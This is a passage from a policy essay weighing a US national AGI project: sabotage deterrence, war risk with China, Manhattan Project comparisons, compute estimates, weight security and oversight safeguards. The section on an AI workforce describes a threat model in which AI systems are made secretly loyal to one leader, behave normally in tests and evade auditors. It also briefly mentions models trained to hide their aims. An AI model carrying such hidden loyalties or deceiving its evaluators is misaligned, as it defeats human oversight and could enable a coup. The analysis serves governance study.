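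Progress is also hard to measure. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely with the method, even though METR staff worked inside the company with Anthropic's permission. A Chinese intelligence officer would normally have less information. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could hide data centres underground or spread training over many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that their supply chains are fragile, and that protecting all of this would take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind. This is convincing while frontier models need huge concentrations of chips, but will be less so if developers learn to train them with far fewer. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state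 must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them.

Even if China could see the programme clearly, sabotage might only slow it down. Developers can restore an earlier saved copy of a model and move work to another site. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two role-playing exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

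Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops to avoid sabotage or carries on and is successfully sabotaged. If sabotage fails half the time, carrying on gives the state an even chance of success, which it would give up by stopping. A rival therefore has to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which takes governments towards more dangerous steps of escalation.

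Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money and time on defences, and might choose less alarming methods of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would at least know its intentions. This is plausible, but the result would be a slower and tenser race, well short of the stability they promise.

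Threats of sabotage also carry risks for the state that makes them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by protecting its data centres and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements, and it would keep an American victory possible.

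Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to ASI risks escalation, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. They are right that governments could think of sabotage without reading a paper about it. But they also want governments to be more willing to accept attacks on ASI projects as self-defence, which would make attacks based on bad intelligence more likely too.

These criticisms do little to strengthen the case for a national programme. A rival's threat can be too vague to deter anyone and still end in an attack, which would leave the United States in a war as well as a race.

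### Why states might start a war, and why they might not

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses three dangers: war, the United States losing the race, and everyone losing control of ASI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rely on the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and all of them can end up in more danger.

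AI could make it harder for rivals to judge each other's military strength, because its capabilities are difficult to measure. Satellite photographs show bombers and missile silos, but not how well a model can plan a military campaign. Two governments might therefore both expect to win a war against each other. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military networks.

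Fear of decline is an old explanation for war. States that expected a rival to become much stronger have sometimes attacked while they still had a chance of winning. An AI race could create this fear quickly, whether or not it was justified. A race would also make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable, and Taiwan is already the most likely cause of a war between the US and China.

Rendall et al. also give good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Most leaders have no experience of ASI and may dismiss it as science fiction. A strike might not destroy the programme. And it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over computer work inside its borders that looks harmless from outside.

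Still, governments have taken comparable risks. President Kennedy was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers. The missiles, though, were visible weapons with a known purpose. Rendall and his co-authors think a state would be most likely to take such a risk over AI if its rival were plainly in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

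### If China does not believe in a decisive advantage

The strongest objection to these warnings is that China may not think ASI would be decisive. Its leaders talk mostly about using AI in industry, and they are not publicly known to have attacked an American data centre, although American companies have been racing towards AGI for years. If they expect AI to spread through the economy as electricity did, they have no reason to start a war over it.

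Katzke and Futerman argue that if China does not believe in a decisive advantage, it is not racing to get one, so the United States does not need a crash programme to beat it. This argument largely works against the Commission's recommendation, which presented China as a competitor in a race to AGI. But it does not address Americans who want a programme for other reasons. They might want dominance for its own sake, or a large lead before China changes its mind.

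A government also needs to be much more confident that AGI would bring domination to start a war than to fund a programme. Suppose Chinese leaders count American domination as a loss of 100. They expect a strike to bring a loss of 30, including retaliation, and to have an even chance of stopping the programme. If they put the probability of domination at q, their expected loss is 100q if they do nothing and 30 + 50q if they strike. They should strike only if q is above 60%. An American government might reasonably fund a programme at 10%, as insurance. If both governments put the probability between 10% and 60%, the United States could race without provoking an attack.

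This is the strongest case that a programme could avoid war, but it depends on Chinese estimates staying low. If the programme went badly, they would probably stay low, but the United States would have gained little. If it went well, each new model would be evidence that ASI was possible and that the United States was about to have it. Chinese estimates would therefore rise fastest as the programme neared success, and American leaders could not be sure when they had passed the point at which China would attack.

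Disbelief in ASI also wouldn't stop a rival from stealing American AI. Chinese developers have already copied American models on a huge scale, and the copies' usefulness to their customers is reason enough to do so.

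## Whether the Manhattan Project is a good model

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a crash programme that succeeded. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, less than three years later. Whether an AGI programme could be as fast depends on how similar the two projects are, and on whether the government would again supply something that nobody else could.

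### The cost, then and now

*Atomic Audit* (1998), a history of American nuclear spending by Stephen Schwartz and his colleagues, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project up to the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's consumer prices. Most of it went on factories. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the explosive form of uranium from the common one, cost about $1.19 billion. Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium, cost $390 million. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, accounted for only about 4% of the total.

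In the Army's official history, *Manhattan* (1985), Vincent Jones puts the peak workforce at about 129,000 people in June 1944, including some 84,500 construction workers. Few of the 129,000 were government employees. The chemical company Du Pont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos.

Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of US economic output. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025, for Epoch AI) puts the same share of today's economy at about $122 billion a year. The table compares this with the Apollo programme and with the investment figures given earlier for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google.

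| | Spending in one year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion (today's equivalent) | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion (today's equivalent) | 0.8% |
| The four companies, 2025 | at least $350 billion | 1.1% |
| The four companies, planned for 2026 | up to $740 billion | 2.4% |

At the 2026 rate, the companies spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project about every seventeen days, though some of that money goes abroad or into things other than AI. In 1942 no company would have built Oak Ridge, because it could not have sold the product. A shortage of money is therefore a poor reason for a government project now, although it was a good one then.

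### How alike the two jobs are

By 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos knew they had to bring enough uranium-235 or plutonium together fast enough to explode, in a casing that an aircraft could carry. They were much less sure how to do it. Groves paid for three ways of enriching uranium and a separate route through plutonium, because nobody could tell him which would work. In the summer of 1944 the physicists realised that the simplest design would fail with plutonium, and the laboratory reorganised around a much harder one. Supporters of a national AGI programme can fairly point out that the government coped well with this uncertainty.

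Everyone would recognise success in the Manhattan Project, because a test would either produce a nuclear explosion or not. An AGI programme has no equivalent test, and the Commission's definition of AGI mixes two standards. Congress could instead fund a narrower, testable goal, such as AI that can carry out a research project without human help. Congress would still have to decide what to do after reaching that goal, because a frontier model can lose its lead within months, while a working bomb design was useful for years.

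The Army was also the only customer for an atomic bomb. AI companies sell to businesses and the public, which brings in money for research and exposes faults that the developers missed. If a national programme took the best models off the market, it would lose this revenue and feedback. If it left them on sale, the laboratories would keep working largely to their customers' priorities. The market is worse at funding protection against foreign spies and tests that delay a profitable product, so the case for public money is stronger there.

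Uranium had few other uses in 1942, so the Army could buy more than a thousand tons of rich Congolese ore from a warehouse on Staten Island without depriving anyone. An AGI programme would have to compete with many other buyers for advanced chips, and with homes and hospitals for electricity. The silver used at Oak Ridge is a closer parallel. The plant's magnets needed enormous coils when copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the Army more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to make them, a kind of help that companies cannot buy.

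The war made recruitment easier for the Manhattan Project. Many of the physicists were refugees from the regimes they feared, and the work seemed urgent to nearly all of them. Leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year at private laboratories, many times the ceiling on ordinary federal salaries. A programme that worked through contractors, as Michael Kuiken proposed, would avoid most of the pay problem. Security clearances would be harder to resolve, because many of the researchers were born in China, but this need not prevent their recruitment. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942.

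### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 and 500 times the largest known run at the time. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend about the same share of national output as the Apollo programme had. They thought such a run would put training compute about two years ahead of its trend.

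They reached the figure in two ways. First, they assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going to things other than hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. Running the resulting chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's American sales and pooled nearly all the chips, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

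Berg and Ho put the power needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could secure this much, because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. This may be too optimistic. They assumed 40% utilisation here as well, but chips in a training run draw most of their full power even when they do only 40% of the arithmetic they could. If Berg and Ho reduced their electricity estimate in the same proportion, the true need could be more than twice as high.

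Seventeen months later, there is no national project, but the four companies plan to spend more in 2026 alone than the $732 billion that Berg and Ho's imagined programme would have spent in three years. The giant training run has not happened either, although their deadline is still a year away. Grok 4, the largest known model of 2025, used an estimated four-hundredth of the compute planned for that run. Epoch AI also projected that about 30 models would pass 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, but according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic stayed below that level for most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

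Developers made rapid progress without a training run close to the size that a national project was supposed to make possible. They still wanted the chips, which they also need for experiments, later stages of training and serving customers. Berg and Ho described what was physically possible without predicting that anyone would do it, so events have not refuted them. But a programme designed in 2025 around one enormous run would have concentrated on something that turned out to matter less than better algorithms.

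Berg and Ho estimate that merging the companies' computing resources alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, this is a one-time gain equivalent to about ten months of progress. Merging the laboratories could slow the search for better algorithms, because fewer independent teams would be trying different ideas. If the yearly gain fell from sixfold to threefold, then after a little over two years the merged project would be behind where separate companies would have been.

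### What the government could add

Electricity is the most obvious thing to add. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch finding that power stations of more than three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. The government could speed this up by simplifying permits, offering federal land and moving power companies up the queue for turbines and transformers. The Manhattan Project had a top priority rating, AAA, and the DX rating would serve a similar purpose. Officials can do much of this without a national AGI programme. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private data centres.

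Pooling chips would require much stronger powers. The Defense Production Act also gives the president powers over the distribution of essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a government could use these powers to take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalising the industry without formally doing so. She adds that whether the law would allow this in practice is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

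The government could also help protect model weights from foreign intelligence services, which companies probably can't do alone. Of these contributions, only pooling the chips clearly requires a single project.

### The German bomb that wasn't

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and at first the fear was reasonable. Germany had seized uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, was working on the problem. The Americans knew little about his progress and assumed the worst.

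Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in 1942, just as the American one was getting started. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on scientists who wrongly believed they were racing, gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The German research that continued cost roughly a thousandth as much as the American project. It never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's team achieved in December 1942.

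British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme, but Groves wanted proof. He had sent a small mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and seize German papers, laboratories and scientists. In November 1944 the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found the papers of one of Heisenberg's colleagues in Strasbourg. They showed that the Germans were about two years behind and nowhere near a bomb.

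Work at Los Alamos continued and even sped up. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason. By then officials had other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and nobody in charge wanted to stop a nearly finished project after spending so much.

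Roosevelt was probably still right to start the Manhattan Project. Given what he knew in 1942, its cost was small compared with the danger of a Nazi bomb. But the Americans began a serious effort to find out what Germany was doing only in late 1943. That delay was understandable, since the Alsos intelligence mission could do little until Allied soldiers reached the German laboratories. The Americans also had no plan for what to do if they learned that Germany was not close to a bomb.

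Washington can check on China much more easily today, so Congress could ask for an assessment of China's aims before funding a programme, and every year afterwards. Congress would also have to say in advance what it would do if the intelligence agencies found no equivalent Chinese programme. Otherwise officials would probably find new reasons to continue, as happened with the Manhattan Project. The agencies could also underestimate China's progress, as they did with the first Soviet bomb, so Congress should be able to use the annual assessment to speed the programme up as well as to stop it.

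### The Genesis Mission

Donald Trump used the Manhattan Project comparison for a different purpose when he launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In his order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that America was in a race for dominance in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order does not mention AGI. It tells the Energy Department to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories to speed up scientific discovery.

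Trump gave the Energy Department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. He gave it 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them, if Congress had provided the money. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, described its purpose as "AI for something — for science, for engineering", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

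The department is paying for research in two phases. Small teams receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and larger teams receive more for three-year projects. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that in July 2026 the department announced 278 awards and showed a recorded demonstration of the platform. Three months later it gave 12 second-phase projects a total of $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). One will build a computer model of an experimental fusion machine, and another will use AI to design chips for extreme cold and radiation.

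Other agencies have joined the Genesis Mission. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put their combined commitments above $5 billion. The Pentagon expected to contribute more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and $1.3 billion in the next, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to their models.

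Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in late November. A Senate draft would provide at most about $468 million for the Genesis Mission's work across three of the department's offices. In early December the department was still running on the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact.

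The Genesis Mission mostly pays scientists to use AI, whereas the Commission wanted to pay companies to build AGI, and the order provides neither multiyear contracts nor a DX rating. Even if agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% of what the Manhattan Project's share of economic output would equal today, and less than 1% of the four companies' planned investment for 2026. The mission does overlap slightly with the Commission's proposal, because it also trains scientific models and builds supercomputers, which could help with a larger effort later.

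The mission's relations with the laboratories are also far from a wartime partnership. Anthropic was among the first companies to collaborate, but by March 2026 it was no longer on the official list of collaborators, after a contract dispute with the Pentagon led to a government-wide ban on its technology.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. He wrote in a post that it would coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" (Associated Press, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Five days before the announcement, he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so the Force's name does not mean that the government is building ASI.

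Clayton chairs the Force. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries are also members (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report is due around 12 February 2027.

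Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, said in an interview quoted by AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) that "the risk of not being first is high," particularly because of America's adversaries. He also said that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. His reasoning is close to the Commission's, and neither said how much of a lead the country should give up for safety.

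The Force has so far dealt mostly with American companies. Its first case involved a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. Michael's group will develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems, according to the White House's account of the first meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The president's science advisers will study risks from cyberattacks, biology and poorly controlled models. Members discussed no new laws or rules. The charter does include the question of whether companies should be legally required to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

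Trump had said he would model the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, but the Space Force is a branch of the armed forces with its own budget, while the Super Intelligence Force is a committee of officials who have other jobs. Unlike the Commission's proposed programme, it has no laboratory, no contracts to award and no instruction to build AGI. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with congressional backing, and the Commission's programme would have needed one from the start. However, a good reporting system could give the government early knowledge of what the companies' unreleased models can do, which the Commission did not request.

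### Apollo, CERN and penicillin

The historian Adam Tooze objects to the Manhattan comparison itself. In an October 2026 column for Caixin, he argued that people who invoke Los Alamos want to create urgency and drama but also to reassure, and that they end up with a sanitised picture of the present. He sees AI as new because a technology with such large geopolitical effects came out of private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

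This is a strong objection to the way politicians use the comparison. In the familiar story, an elected government decides to build a weapon, keeps control of it and wins a just war. Calling today's AI industry a Manhattan Project suggests that the government is in charge. The real history is less tidy and less reassuring, since the project also relied on large companies and led to the bombing of Hiroshima. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies benefit from such comparisons, using the Manhattan Project and Apollo to make any limit on their power look unpatriotic.

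Both examples are successes, but government programmes have also failed. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason. American officials were alarmed and started their own programme. The Japanese researchers built working machines, but they had bet on specialised hardware and logic programming, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them. The project is a closer match to an AGI programme than the atomic bomb is in one respect, because nobody knew in advance which approach to AI would work. A national programme that depended on one approach would run the same risk.

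Apollo is a better model than the Manhattan Project if safety and openness matter most. NASA worked in public towards a goal that anyone could check. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, it flew no crews for more than twenty months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it still reached the Moon before its deadline. So a government can pause for safety in the middle of a race. Pausing may have been easier then because a Soviet landing would have damaged American prestige, whereas many people in Washington think losing a race to AGI would do the country much more harm.

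CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows how countries can share machines that are too expensive for most of them to build alone. It publishes its results and does no military work. But its subject has little commercial value, and it moves slowly. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first ran it in 2008. A similar body might suit research on AI safety, where countries gain from sharing what they learn, but it would be poorly suited to a race to build AGI first.

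Ordinary wartime procurement may be the best comparison for what the Commission actually requested. During the Second World War the US government wanted far more penicillin than anyone could make. It helped more than twenty drug companies get scarce equipment, encouraged them to share what they learned about production, and bought most of the output, all without merging them. American production rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

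The Commission's long contracts and priority ratings belong to this tradition and suit an industry that already has money, competing suppliers and a few severe shortages. But the army could give penicillin to wounded soldiers without worrying about who controlled the drug companies. If the government helped private laboratories build AGI in the same way, the laboratories would still own the models and decide, within the terms of their contracts, what to do with them.

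## Who would control a single national project

Some supporters of a national effort want the government to merge the leading American laboratories into one project. They think contracts and priority ratings would leave too much power with private companies, which they do not trust to keep superintelligence safe from spies or to use it responsibly. A merger would only transfer that power, so its merits depend on who would run the project and who could overrule them.

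### The case for merging

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In June 2024 he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions for chips and power. As of December 2026, the laboratories are still separate, and no federal programme comes close to this.

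Aschenbrenner presents the merger mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is better than the alternatives. A single project could delay a risky training run without falling behind an American competitor. It could guard model weights the way states guard weapons, and it would answer to an elected government. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and points out that nobody keeps the state's nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own. Companies' internal checks have a poor record. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week.

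He is skeptical of officials. The first government committee on uranium gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and its successors ignored a British report on the bomb for months. But he claims that leaving superintelligence to startups would be worse.

Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they rate the risk of misuse as low under one and high under lightly regulated companies, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models in a national project. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases, and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as high under a national project and medium under the companies.

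### Guarding the weights

A very large model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a thumb-sized drive. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. The developer can't simply lock the weights away, because it has to load them onto thousands of chips and let staff and software use them all day. Limiting outgoing data helps. If only 10 gigabytes a day could leave the building, the same theft would take 100 days, giving the developer more time in which it might notice.

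The people and the equipment are harder to secure. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) report on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers. They conclude that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. Insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights. Most of the sources are anonymous, so readers cannot check the strongest claims, and Harris and Harris run a consultancy that advises the government on such matters. The general picture is still believable. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND found that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined state without government help.

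A merger would not fix all the problems Harris and Harris found. Data centres rely on components made in China, some of which a spy could tamper with. Replacing those suppliers would take years, so a government project that started now would initially depend on parts that officials could not fully trust. The government has also failed to protect its own data. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken security-clearance records on about 21.5 million people.

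The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for keeping a national project secret. It posted armed guards, censored mail, and kept most workers ignorant of what they were making, but Soviet intelligence still had at least two sources on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs had arrived with a group of British scientists, and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, volunteered his help. Because neither knew about the other, Moscow could check their reports against each other. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which implies that the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted five or six years instead of four.

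Stolen weights would probably save a rival more time than stolen bomb drawings saved the Soviet Union. Even with the drawings, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A country that stole a finished model would need only enough chips to run it, and could start the same day.

Congress would have to judge whether one project would be easier to defend than several. Suppose three companies each have an independent 30% chance of losing their best model to a foreign state. The chance that at least one loses it is 66%, so even a single project with a 50% chance of losing its model would be an improvement. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, lists some effects that would offset this advantage. A national project would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it would also have more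 staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try.

The government could also protect several companies at once, by supplying security or requiring it. The risk of theft is therefore a strong argument for government help with security, but a much weaker one for merging the laboratories.

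### A workforce without refusals

Even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person, behaving normally in tests but serving that person when it mattered. And a few people could keep the best AI for themselves, which would give them better hackers, weapon designers and political strategists than everyone else put together.

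Inside a national project, these dangers could build on one another. The director could first replace his researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions, perhaps only because they work faster. He could then tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next. The armed forces would buy systems built this way. No other person would need to know about the loyalty, and outside auditors would miss it because their own AI is weaker than the project's.

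Today's models could not carry out this scenario. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but only crudely, and Forethought says such deception is still easy to discover. The first step looks closer than it did when Forethought described it in April 2025, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though people still direct the research.

A company's chief executive could try the same thing. A single project would make this easier, because no rival would have AI capable of inspecting the project's systems or monitoring them once the army was using them. The project would also not be competing for customers, so it would have less reason to share its best models. If one supplier built every military system, a single hidden loyalty could affect all of them.

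Aschenbrenner trusts the government because its laws, courts and customs have restrained it for centuries. One custom he mentions is that generals refuse illegal orders, but an AI workforce could remove that restraint. The Constitution has survived while people carried out the government's orders, so its record is weaker evidence of how well it would restrain a government that no longer needs people to carry them out.

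Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders too, as Forethought recommends. It also recommends that the armed forces buy from several suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules are sensible, but somebody has to decide what a military AI does when the president and a court disagree about what is legal. If it obeys the president, the rule against following illegal orders gives little protection when it is most needed.

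Harris and Harris instead suggest modelling control on the nuclear chain of command, so that nobody could use superintelligence unchecked. The comparison does not support them well, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. People accept this partly because the decision may have to come within minutes, and partly because a warhead, unlike superintelligence, could not help a president watch opponents or win elections at home.

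### Congress and the courts

Secrecy makes a project harder to supervise as well as harder to spy on. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, dropped an inquiry into the Hanford plutonium plant because the secretary of war asked him to. He received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. By then, Stalin's spies had been reporting on it for years. Most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing what the money was for.

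Congress oversaw nuclear weapons more closely after the war. In 1946 it set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and required the new civilian agency in charge of the weapons to keep the committee fully informed. AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* similarly proposes a select committee on AGI. Members with security clearances and their own technical staff could question the project's leaders in private. They would also need some independence from the technology's supporters, because the atomic committee became one of nuclear power's keenest promoters.

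Courts can stop a president when people know what he is doing. In 1952 the Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills within two months. A secret project would be much harder to challenge. In 1953 the same court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash, even though no judge had read it. The report became public about fifty years later. It described poor maintenance and, according to the families, contained no real secrets. Even a successful lawsuit against an AGI project might come too late if the project could train a new generation of models before the first hearing.

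Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. Federal law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how large the risks are and when they will arrive. She points to a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

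### Seven ways to fail

Barnett and Scher list the ways a US national project could go wrong, roughly in the order they might happen:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. The project provokes sabotage or war.
4. Progress stalls, because the project runs out of computing power or because current methods reach a limit.
5. People lose control of the AI, either because alignment is too hard or because they rushed it.
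6. The project builds superintelligence but gains no decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. Government fails. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or leaders fear abuse so much that they never use it, or the public will not accept what they want to do with it.

Any one of these would defeat the project's purpose, and several would be catastrophes. Some of the remedies conflict. Stricter secrecy makes theft less likely, but it alarms China and helps anyone inside who wants to seize power. A long pause for safety gives China time to catch up.

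### Seven safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised AGI project safer if the government pursues one. She takes no position on whether it should.

- **Reporting.** Technical teams report dangerous abilities at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list. Urgent warnings go through a channel like CRITIC, which the government uses for intelligence that cannot wait. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
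- **Pauses.** Any technical employee can halt a training run through a duty officer, who stays away from the model so that it cannot manipulate him. Longer halts need more senior approval. The president can also order one.
- **A board.** Congress gives civilian experts the power to block new training runs and new uses of a model. The developers must first convince them, with evidence, that the next step is safe.
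- **Audit and risk monitoring.** An inspector general with technical staff checks whether the project follows its rules. A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people taking the risks do not also measure them.
- **Intelligence and crisis planning.** A separate office tracks China's progress and plans for events such as stolen weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup. The builders have no control over it, so they cannot exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify going faster.
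- **Verification.** A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an international agreement, such as chips that need a licence to run.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI researchers may have and how far they may speed up the work. A thirtyfold acceleration could require thirty times as many hours of human review.

The board is the most important safeguard because it makes the final decision in most of the others. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority for the most consequential votes and suggests two nuclear safety bodies as models. One has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. If approval required four votes, the president's party could not approve a dangerous model by itself.

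The board's independence would be fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, and that June he removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the other body Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model. If the president can replace the board, it offers little protection against a reckless president, though it can still give a cautious one good advice. She excludes the concentration of power from her proposals, except for advising the project to plan for a coup from within.

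### Whether it would ever pause

A single project could set one threshold for stopping without worrying about American competitors, but Forethought doubts that the project's leaders would use this freedom. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, stopping when the project reached the threshold would look like giving up, even if its lead over China were larger than the separate companies would have had.

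Aschenbrenner imagines a situation in which alignment tests are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help to resolve the ambiguity, but new intelligence suggests that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead. He wants serious people in charge of deciding whether to delay, but does not say what they should decide.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be unable to show that much more advanced models are safe before training them, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. Pausing is hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim of reaching AGI first. If Congress told a project to be both first and safe, without saying which mattered more, the director would decide, and would probably favour being first because the project was created for that purpose.

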